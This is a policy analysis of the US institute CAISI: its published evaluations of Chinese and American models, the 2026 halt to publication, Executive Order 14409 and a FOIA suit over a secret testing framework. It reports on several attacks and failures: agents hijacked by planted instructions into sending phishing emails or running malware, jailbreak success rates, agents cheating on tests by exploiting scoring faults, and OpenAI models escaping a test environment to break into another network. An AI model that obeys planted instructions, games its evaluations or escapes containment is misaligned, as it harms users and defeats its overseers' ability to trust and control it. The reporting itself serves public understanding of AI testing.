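The institute said it had done "more than 40" evaluations, so the five published reports amount to slightly less than 12.5% of that number. The count of five may be incomplete, because NIST's own list of the institute's news to mid-2026 leaves out the report on Kimi K2 Thinking and could have left out others.

The share also depends on what the institute counts as one evaluation. The September 2025 report covered three models, so the five reports covered seven in total, or 17.5% of 40. The institute also scored seven American models for comparison in its reports on Chinese ones. Including those brings the total to 14, or 35%, and still leaves at least 26 evaluations that the public has not seen.

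Both reports from 2024 are about American models, and all six since Trump returned to office are about Chinese ones. The last three came out after June 2026, when the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

### The American models of 2024

The American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results within about a month of each release. They compared each model with others on biology, hacking and software development. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models.

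The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institute published this unflattering result about an American product, which it had obtained through access that Anthropic gave voluntarily. A voluntary agreement therefore did not necessarily prevent publication once the model was on sale.

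### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI's first report under its new name was about DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The main results were:

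- On software and hacking tasks, where the gap was largest, the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best.
- One American model did similar work for 35% less, on average, across 13 performance benchmarks.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them from the user's task. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware, all in a simulation.
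- With a common jailbreak, that same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support the first remark for the models CAISI tested, but the second is a policy opinion that appears near the top of an announcement of technical findings.

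In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, with less of this language. It called the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, though still behind the leading American ones. In censorship tests, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Kimi also outscored gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of eight benchmarks. CAISI published these scores but did not draw attention to the comparison.

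### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of May 2026

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single figure from nine benchmarks, staff borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

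p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Staff find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of results, then plot each model's ability against its release date.

CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, Opus would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

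| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
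| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek matched or beat Opus 4.6 on science problems and on all three mathematics tests. Its deficit came mostly from hacking, abstract puzzles and translating programs.

CAISI's finding on cost was nearly the opposite of its September finding. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that performed about as well at a similar price per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. The inclusion of this result suggests that CAISI was not publishing only bad news about Chinese models.

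### Objections to the DeepSeek evaluations

DeepSeek's own technical report rates V4 Pro higher than CAISI's does. It puts the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Each side chose its own benchmarks, so a sceptic could accuse either of picking the ones that suited it.

CAISI said it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and had not selected them by their results. Staff also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it unlikely that they had set the model up badly. DeepSeek could not easily have trained on two of the benchmarks, because their tasks were not public. That is a sound reason to keep tasks secret, but it also prevents outsiders from checking PortBench, which CAISI built itself and on which DeepSeek did poorly.

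The weighting is easier to dispute. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so abstract reasoning counted as much as mathematics, although V4 Pro took only one abstract reasoning test and three mathematics tests. The hacking score also depended on a single new test, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the tasks. A different weighting could have narrowed the eight-month gap but probably would not have closed it, because the mathematics tests were so easy for all these models that their results do little to show which is best.

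A more serious problem concerns system-level safeguards, which are protections, such as filters, that a developer adds around the model itself. An appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that staff switched off the American models' safeguards when measuring capabilities, but switched them on when measuring resistance to misuse and hijacking. The Chinese models ran without added safeguards in both kinds of test.

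Each choice is reasonable by itself. Switching the safeguards off shows the most a model can do, and switching them on shows what the public would encounter. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers gets no added filters either. But together the two sets of results show the American models both at their most capable and at their best protected, a combination no ordinary customer can buy. The September 2025 announcement doesn't describe how staff configured the American models that answered only 8% of malicious requests, so the same doubt applies to that comparison.

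The test of party narratives has a different weakness, which is that it looks only for the Chinese government's talking points. It can show that a model repeats Beijing's line but not whether an American model leans towards Washington's, and CAISI has published no test for that.

### Research on hijacking and cheating

CAISI has criticised American models in its research, though not in reports on individual products. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models by planting instructions in the emails, websites or code that the agents read. The participants succeeded at least once against every model.

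Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round, so a tester short of time should start with the most robust model. CAISI helped design the analysis and was to receive the contest data. Its post does not name the best or worst performers and leaves that detail to the research paper, which CAISI wrote with Gray Swan, the British institute and several AI companies.

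In a separate write-up, CAISI describes using AI tools to search the transcripts of its own tests for cheating. An AI agent may look up the answer or exploit a fault in the scoring, and so get credit for a task it did not do. The problem affects every score in CAISI's reports, because a model that cheats more will seem more capable. Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders look for cheating too, but transcripts of hacking tasks would also contain working attacks.

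### Is the pattern political?

One explanation is that the government publishes criticism of Chinese models and tests American ones in private because it wants American AI to sell. The choice of subject is political, and the administration says so. According to NIST, Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". NIST also lists assessing American systems among the institute's tasks, but doesn't call for publishing the results.

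The published reports have been politically useful. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking that CAISI's research remain public where possible. He valued the DeepSeek findings because they help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd 2026). In November a joint report by two House committees cited NIST's finding that a model from Z.ai, also called Zhipu, was the most capable open-weight model at hacking (House Homeland Security Committee 2026). American companies can use the reports too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues 2026), cites the same finding. It reports that in Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques defeated the Chinese model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models.

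The reports include both favorable and unfavorable findings, so they do not read like propaganda. CAISI found that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2 and that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but also that it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits.

The other explanation is confidentiality, since CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model but not to test an open-weight Chinese one. The confidentiality terms of the developers' agreements do not appear to be public. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's partnerships with the American and British institutes as a way to build public trust in advanced AI, which is hard to do if the results are not published.

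If the agreements are CRADAs, federal law forbids NIST from disclosing trade secrets that a company brings to the work. It also allows, but does not require, NIST to withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years.

For now, the public learns of many American results from the companies. CyberScoop reported OpenAI's account of its work with the two institutes, which included two new vulnerabilities found with NIST's help. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing them, but the company chose what to include, as with system cards.

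Confidentiality explains the silence about unreleased models well, but it explains less once a model is on sale. The British institute, UK AISI, also depends on developers for access, yet it published its hacking tests of GPT-5.5 and named the model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, and a simulated multi-step attack that only one earlier model had completed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of test results into a public account of how models are changing. CAISI could do the same without embarrassing any one company. However, British agreements may allow more disclosure, and UK AISI has no duty to promote American products.

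CAISI's practice is also inconsistent. Its GLM-5.2 report names Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and gives their scores with system-level safeguards disabled, a configuration the public cannot use. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, these models scored 57%, 38% and 41% respectively, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. The report is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have released it at least nine days after that date.

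Days later, on 23 July, the two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 without naming the American models they compared it with. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the unnamed models averaged 76.2% against Kimi's 32.2%. That average is well above Mythos Preview's score in the GLM-5.2 report, so the group probably included newer models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) refer to their "publicly available versions", so the models were not secret. The companies may have asked for anonymity, or officials may have become more cautious after June. The British institute is less likely to have insisted on anonymity, because it was willing to name GPT-5.5 in its own work.

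American open-weight models are the best test of the two explanations, because CAISI needs nobody's permission to evaluate them. If confidentiality fully explained the pattern, the institute should have published reports on some of them. It tested gpt-oss in 2025, but only for comparison, and none of its published reports is about an American open-weight model. One reason may be that the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Still, American businesses use gpt-oss and would benefit from a report on how easily attackers can hijack it.

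Most likely, the administration's stated priorities explain the institute's reports on Chinese models, and confidentiality explains much of its silence about unreleased American models. Neither is a good reason for publishing nothing devoted to a released American model since December 2024. There is no public evidence that an official blocked a result because it made an American company look bad. But the institute gives much less help to a customer choosing between two American products than to one choosing between an American product and a Chinese one.

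### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful document would be a dated list of the 40 or more evaluations, showing each model's developer and whether the model was on sale at the time. It would contain no test results, so publishing it would carry little security risk, although NIST might have to leave out the names of unannounced products.

| Evidence | Would suggest politics | Would suggest confidentiality |
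|---|---|---|
| List of evaluations | Many concern American models already on sale | Most concern models the developers never released |
| Unpublished tests of Chinese open-weight models | They exist, and the results are favourable | There are few, or the results are incomplete |
| Publication terms in the agreements | CAISI may publish after release without consent | The developer can veto publication at any time |
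| Letters asking developers for consent | The developer agreed and officials still refused | The developer refused, or asked for anonymity |

Some of this evidence could be read in more than one way. A developer might refuse consent because it expects officials to take its side, and an agency that wants to avoid a dispute might never ask for it. The agreements may also have changed since 2024, when the institute published unflattering results about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing the old terms with the current ones would show whether and when the companies gained a veto.

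## The 2026 order to stop publishing model evaluations

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had directed the institute to pause its public reports on AI models. If the Journal was right, the directive applied to a whole class of findings, including some the institute had yet to make, whereas the 2024 red-teaming report was a single document that NIST left unpublished. In May the institute had withdrawn a web page about its testing agreements, and on 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that put security agencies in charge of a new, classified testing process.

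### The announcement that disappeared

On Tuesday 5 May the institute, then called CAISI, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could thoroughly examine the models' dangerous abilities. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The announcement did not mention publishing any results.

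The page stayed up for about three days. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) dates its removal to Friday, 8 May. Reuters found that the following Monday the link led to an error message and later to the institute's home page (Rozen, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House gave Reuters an explanation. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why.

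*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku of the Washington Post, gives the fullest account of the background. It describes an administration "sharply split" over whether intelligence agencies should have a bigger role in evaluating models, and cites anonymous sources, one of whom called the dispute a "knife fight". In the wording Uren quotes, the Post attributed the page's removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, which leaves unclear what the White House was sensitive about.

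The reason may have been the dispute over who should run model evaluations. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, wanted a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a repost that quotes the Post at length, adds that Commerce officials opposed the plan. Some people in the department thought CAISI was better placed to do the work because it had already built an evaluation system and hired specialists. An announcement that three large developers had signed with CAISI would have strengthened their case during the dispute.

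The White House may also have worried that the page looked like regulation. Axios published *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) the day before the announcement, and Politico ran a similar story the next day. That week Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government could test new models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. Within hours Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". By Thursday the administration was distancing itself from tighter rules, according to Uren, and on Friday the page came down. The agreements were voluntary, but news of government tests before release would have weakened that message.

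The dates fit the second explanation slightly better, though both could be true. A security problem with the page is less likely, because reporters had already covered the announcement and staff could have cut a sensitive sentence and left the rest. Nothing public suggests that the agreements themselves lapsed.

As a news release, the page also lacked the protection that the Commerce Department's communications rules give to research.

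### What Executive Order 14409 says

An earlier version of the order would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web, which relied on a draft obtained by Axios. The draft also gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Trump cancelled the first signing at the last minute on 21 May, saying he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to hold off, and dropped his opposition once the examination period was cut to 30 days.

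Trump signed the final version on 2 June. The text the White House issued does not name CAISI. Section 3, on frontier models, divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who is in charge | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Its director speaks for Commerce in consultations |
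| Decide whether a model meets the threshold | The director of the NSA | None named |
| Share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The same three agencies | Consultation |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | The same three agencies | Consultation |

The NSA handles electronic spying and codebreaking, and CISA defends civilian government networks. Before designating a model, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA, and others in the Department of War. The director does not have to consult Commerce, although it runs the only one of these offices whose main job is testing AI models.

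Whether a model is "covered" depends only on how well it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A model that was excellent at helping people make biological weapons but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. The order does not specify how capable a model must be to qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, pointed out this gap and gave 1 August as the agencies' deadline for filling it.

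The clause on sharing is short, and people have read it differently. Senator Ted Budd took it to mean that the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see an assessment. Grammatically, the director seems to decide only whether a model is covered, which would leave the three agencies to decide together on sharing. The difference may be small in practice, because the Treasury would find it hard to overrule an NSA objection to releasing classified results. On either reading, the order does not provide for telling the public.

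### The reported directive

The Journal's story appeared a week after the signing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* gives a fairly full summary. Unnamed sources told the Journal that CAISI would pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order, but would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the directive, and described the order as a victory for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

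Other officials were unhappy. Some believed the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's sources. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen CAISI.

Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". She neither confirmed nor denied the directive.

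Nobody has published a written version of the order. Cairncross may have given it in a memo, an email or a meeting. His office is outside the Commerce Department, whose rules give the White House no formal role in clearing NIST's publications. Presumably either someone at Commerce passed the order on or CAISI's leaders decided they had to obey it, but it is not clear which.

Later accounts add less confirmation than their number suggests, because some rely on the Journal's article. Budd's letter cites it as the source for the directive, and a House Democrat who wrote in August cited it along with Transformer's analysis. The accounts also differ on what was stopped. The Journal described only a pause in reports on model reviews, while Transformer wrote that the administration had "stopped" CAISI from publishing its assessments. The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute had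 stopped publishing its research, which, taken literally, would cover nearly everything the institute does.

### Whether the order required a halt

Executive Order 14409 contains no instruction to stop publishing anything. It classifies the new benchmarking process, and presumably its results, but CAISI's evaluations used separate tests under an unclassified mission. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it provides no grounds for withholding a report on censorship or chemistry. A standard clause at the end preserves each department's existing legal powers. When the Congressional Research Service explained the order to Congress in July, it listed each agency's tasks and deadlines and mentioned no limit on what NIST may publish.

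Officials must therefore have made a separate decision, though the order may still help explain it. If the NSA was about to choose a secret threshold, public scores from CAISI could help outsiders work out roughly where it lay. It would also be confusing for CAISI to publish results while the NSA classified results on the same models, and a short pause would give them time to agree on who did what. These are sensible reasons to wait a few weeks, but the administration has not given them publicly.

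Executive Order 14409 contains no ban, so officials could not rely on it to override the Commerce rules' protection for research. They would need a weaker argument, such as that an unpublished White House instruction has the same effect as a ban in the order.

### The security case

Anthropic's model Mythos had changed the government's view of the risks that spring. The company said Mythos was better than people at finding flaws in software. At first it gave access only to selected companies and organisations, which used the model to look for weaknesses. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly fixed about 270 bugs it had found with Mythos and other models.

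A flaw is most dangerous after someone has found it and before users have installed a fix, because anyone else with a similar model might find and exploit it. The Post described widespread concern that even inexperienced hackers could use such a model against the power grid, banks or government agencies. The Journal linked the directive to worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

These worries explain why intelligence agencies want to test the models. *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (Defense One, May 2026) reported that the NSA was already testing Mythos. The title quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, on access to the best hacking tools. The NSA has expertise and secret knowledge that a small civilian office cannot match. A serious test of hacking ability might use real, unpatched flaws in systems the government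 depends on, so nobody would want that test published.

Secret testing by the NSA does not by itself justify stopping CAISI from publishing. A further argument is that a published evaluation could show attackers which model to use, which targets it handles best, and how to get the most out of it. Mozilla's experience makes this last risk credible. Uren reports that Mozilla credited much of its success to its "harnesses", the software that steers a model and filters its output, and that it had found complex flaws even with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A detailed description of a government harness could therefore be more useful to a hacker than the score it produced. CAISI also tests models with their safeguards removed, so its results could show a thief what a stolen copy could do.

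### Objections to the halt

Most critics accept that some details should stay secret but object to withholding everything else. CAISI has repeatedly published scores and general descriptions of tests without releasing the harness, the prompts or the working attacks. The order also directs the agencies to give assessments to developers and researchers where appropriate, which implies that some sharing is safe.

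Even when CAISI publishes nothing, attackers can also still learn from companies which models are good at hacking. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and Mozilla described its own methods in a blog post. The directive did not bind either of them, and the order expressly rules out making developers seek permission to release a model. Without CAISI's evaluations, the public loses tests done by an office that doesn't sell models.

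Budd argued in his letter that open findings help later researchers and the whole field of AI testing, and that CAISI helps companies and independent groups understand new models. Published evaluations would also help security teams. Five Democratic senators described a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network. The senators wrote that the victim had to use a Chinese model in its response because American models' refusals hindered the investigation. With a published comparison of how models handle defensive work, a security team would know in advance which ones to rely on.

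The agencies now in charge may not be able to do what CAISI did. The Brennan Center reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and thought the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead on AI risks outside banking. Uren wanted intelligence agencies to take part in testing but not to control it, because a model's help with chemical or biological weapons is outside the NSA's main expertise. According to The Next Web, Commerce officials feared that developers would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the results as a weapon. These objections also bear on publication, because outsiders have little chance of noticing weak staff or blind spots in a secret process.

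The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models and cyber threats are a target for hackers. Withholding evaluations reduces what an attacker can learn from a website, but it does not protect the files stored in those systems.

The security case for the order is hardest to reconcile with what CAISI published after June. In July it released a report on GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, that included scores for building working attacks. On 23 July CAISI and the UK AISI reported that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits. Their assessment notes that Moonshot planned to let the public download the model by 27 July. If published evaluations help hackers, these are among the worst to publish, because no company can cut off someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.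 Findings about American models available only through the developer's own service would be safer to publish, because the developer can block an abusive account or add a filter.

A good reply is that defenders needed a warning about the Chinese models because nobody could recall them, and that hackers would have found out for themselves within days. But this is an argument for publishing, and much of it applies to American models too.

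On balance, the security argument supports delaying publication of particular findings, such as a new attack method or an unfixed flaw, and keeping test materials secret indefinitely. It gives little support to a general halt with no published terms and no end date.

### Letters from Congress

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote a friendly letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He agreed with the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure, praised the NSA and suggested that it and CAISI work together. He asked officials to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Under that wording, the administration could still withhold anything it considered dangerous. The Office of Senator Budd used a blunter title for its 30 June press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume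 Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

By August the Commerce Department had given Congress another reason to ask questions. On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a national security concern that it did not disclose, which people later described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Customers who lost access had no published government evaluation to help them judge whether the jailbreak was serious.

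On 3 August, Senators Adam Schiff, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly took up this case in a letter to six senior officials, including Cairncross and Lutnick (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what public process and standards the administration would use to restrict a model, which agencies would evaluate the risks, what part CAISI would have, and whether independent experts could join the classified benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They did not ask about the halt to CAISI's reports.

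Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the "specific justifications" for removing the May page and blocking the reports (Khanna, 2026). He set a deadline of 1 September.

Khanna also made a narrower complaint, citing reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the institute to study these and publish the results "as appropriate". The July reports fit his description. CAISI (2026) set out to assess the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, and the Kimi K3 assessment was about cyber capabilities. The December 2025 report on an earlier Kimi model had included a measure of how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

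Concern about hacking cannot explain this omission, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a chatbot repeats Beijing's views. CAISI may have lacked the staff or time for those tests, or officials may have decided that the results were no longer appropriate to publish. Khanna asked whether CAISI would run such tests on future Chinese models, and a direct answer would help explain the omission.

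No reply to any of these letters appears to be public. The administration may have answered privately or given members of Congress closed briefings, as officials often do when a subject is classified.

### The position in late 2026

The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute, pointing instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

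The Associated Press overstated the case. The institute had released the two reports in July and its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. In late October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from the company's work with the institute. On 24 November NIST invited comments on SP 2400-801, the institute's draft guidance on measuring uplift.

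The publication dates alone would not have revealed a halt. Before June, the institute had gone 73 days and then 140 days between reports on Chinese models. After its report of 1 May 2026, it published nothing similar for at least 77 days, which is within that earlier range, and then published three evaluations in about two months. No more appear to have followed by early December, 79 days after the last. The absence of reports devoted to American models is also weak evidence of a halt, because it began in December 2024.

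Officials may have lifted the pause quietly in July, although the classified process was not due until 1 August and the Journal had said the pause would last while the administration carried out the order. They may instead have exempted Chinese models, which would be consistent with every evaluation published since. Or they may have approved each report individually. If so, the Kimi K3 assessment was perhaps harder to refuse because its British co-authors could have published their own results anyway. Individual approval would be the closest of the three to political clearance in the ordinary sense, and the hardest to detect from outside.

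The reports published since June include hacking results, so whoever approved them was willing to release sensitive findings. The institute has also continued to publish methods and guidance. If the directive is still in force, it probably mainly affects evaluations of American models, and the institute was already publishing none of those. The administration has never publicly confirmed that there was a pause or announced that it is over.

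## The unpublished testing framework and the freedom-of-information case

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before their developers release them. The White House finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August 2026 and decided not to publish it. The order classifies the government's benchmarks for hacking ability, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires its release. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, has since sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see the text.

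### What the framework contains and who has read it

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from the order, which lists what the framework should cover. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a developer would work with the government to determine whether a new model is covered, then give officials access for up to 30 days before release. The framework should set rules for that period on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and should identify the "trusted partners" who may use a model early.

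Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the framework exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering adding them. It therefore applies mainly to closed American models. The text is only seven pages long, according to an index that the government later gave Protect Democracy, so it probably contains procedures rather than detailed tests.

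Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios. On 4 August officials went over the framework with company staff in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts could be right if only a few small firms attended. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that American allies outside the process also had to guess at the contents, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

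The secrecy could weaken the framework because participation is voluntary. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes industry concern that firms that had not been briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the review. At the same meeting, officials said they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

### Judging a test by secret standards

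If a developer announces that its model has completed the government's review, a bank that wants to buy the model can't tell whether testers tried to make it break into a network or only checked the developer's paperwork. The bank also doesn't know what result the testers would have treated as dangerous, or whether a rival's model had to meet the same standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compares the situation with bank supervision, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation.

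Unequal treatment is a particular concern because the government now helps decide who gets a new model first. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that companies outside the scheme cannot know why officials excluded them, and that the public cannot rule out favouritism. The complaint offers no evidence that officials have favoured anyone under the framework, but secrecy would make favouritism hard to detect.

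Safety researchers have a similar problem. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy argues that people trying to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure or whether its requirements conflict with their fixes. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* argues from leaked details that the framework does not seem to address many of the main safety concerns, but outsiders cannot check that criticism without the text either.

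The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. That is a good reason to withhold the test tasks and perhaps the threshold, since a developer who knew them could train a model for the test or keep its score just below the threshold. But the government could publish its procedures and the kinds of ability it tests without revealing either, much as the institute did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to El-Mallawany (2026), *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, CAISI's founding director, Jake Taylor, went further in an August essay, arguing that trusted, independent testing standards matter more than any risk from disclosure.

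In a September letter, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the largest AI companies because their competitors have to work without knowing the rules.

### From the request to the refusal

Protect Democracy sent its FOIA requests on 7 August, six days after the deadline for the framework. They went to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. The group asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched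 in July where government and industry coordinate on software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

FOIA gives an agency ten days to decide whether to handle an urgent request ahead of others. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the export-control bureau had not acknowledged the requests by the end of August, according to El-Mallawany, one of the group's lawyers. The science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment, so El-Mallawany pasted the text into an email and resent it on 25 August.

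On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster processing. The group argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so an answer on the usual schedule would come after officials had applied the framework several times.

The science office responded first, with 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the first 20 or so, which are almost entirely greyed out. According to Marcus, the pages reveal little except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

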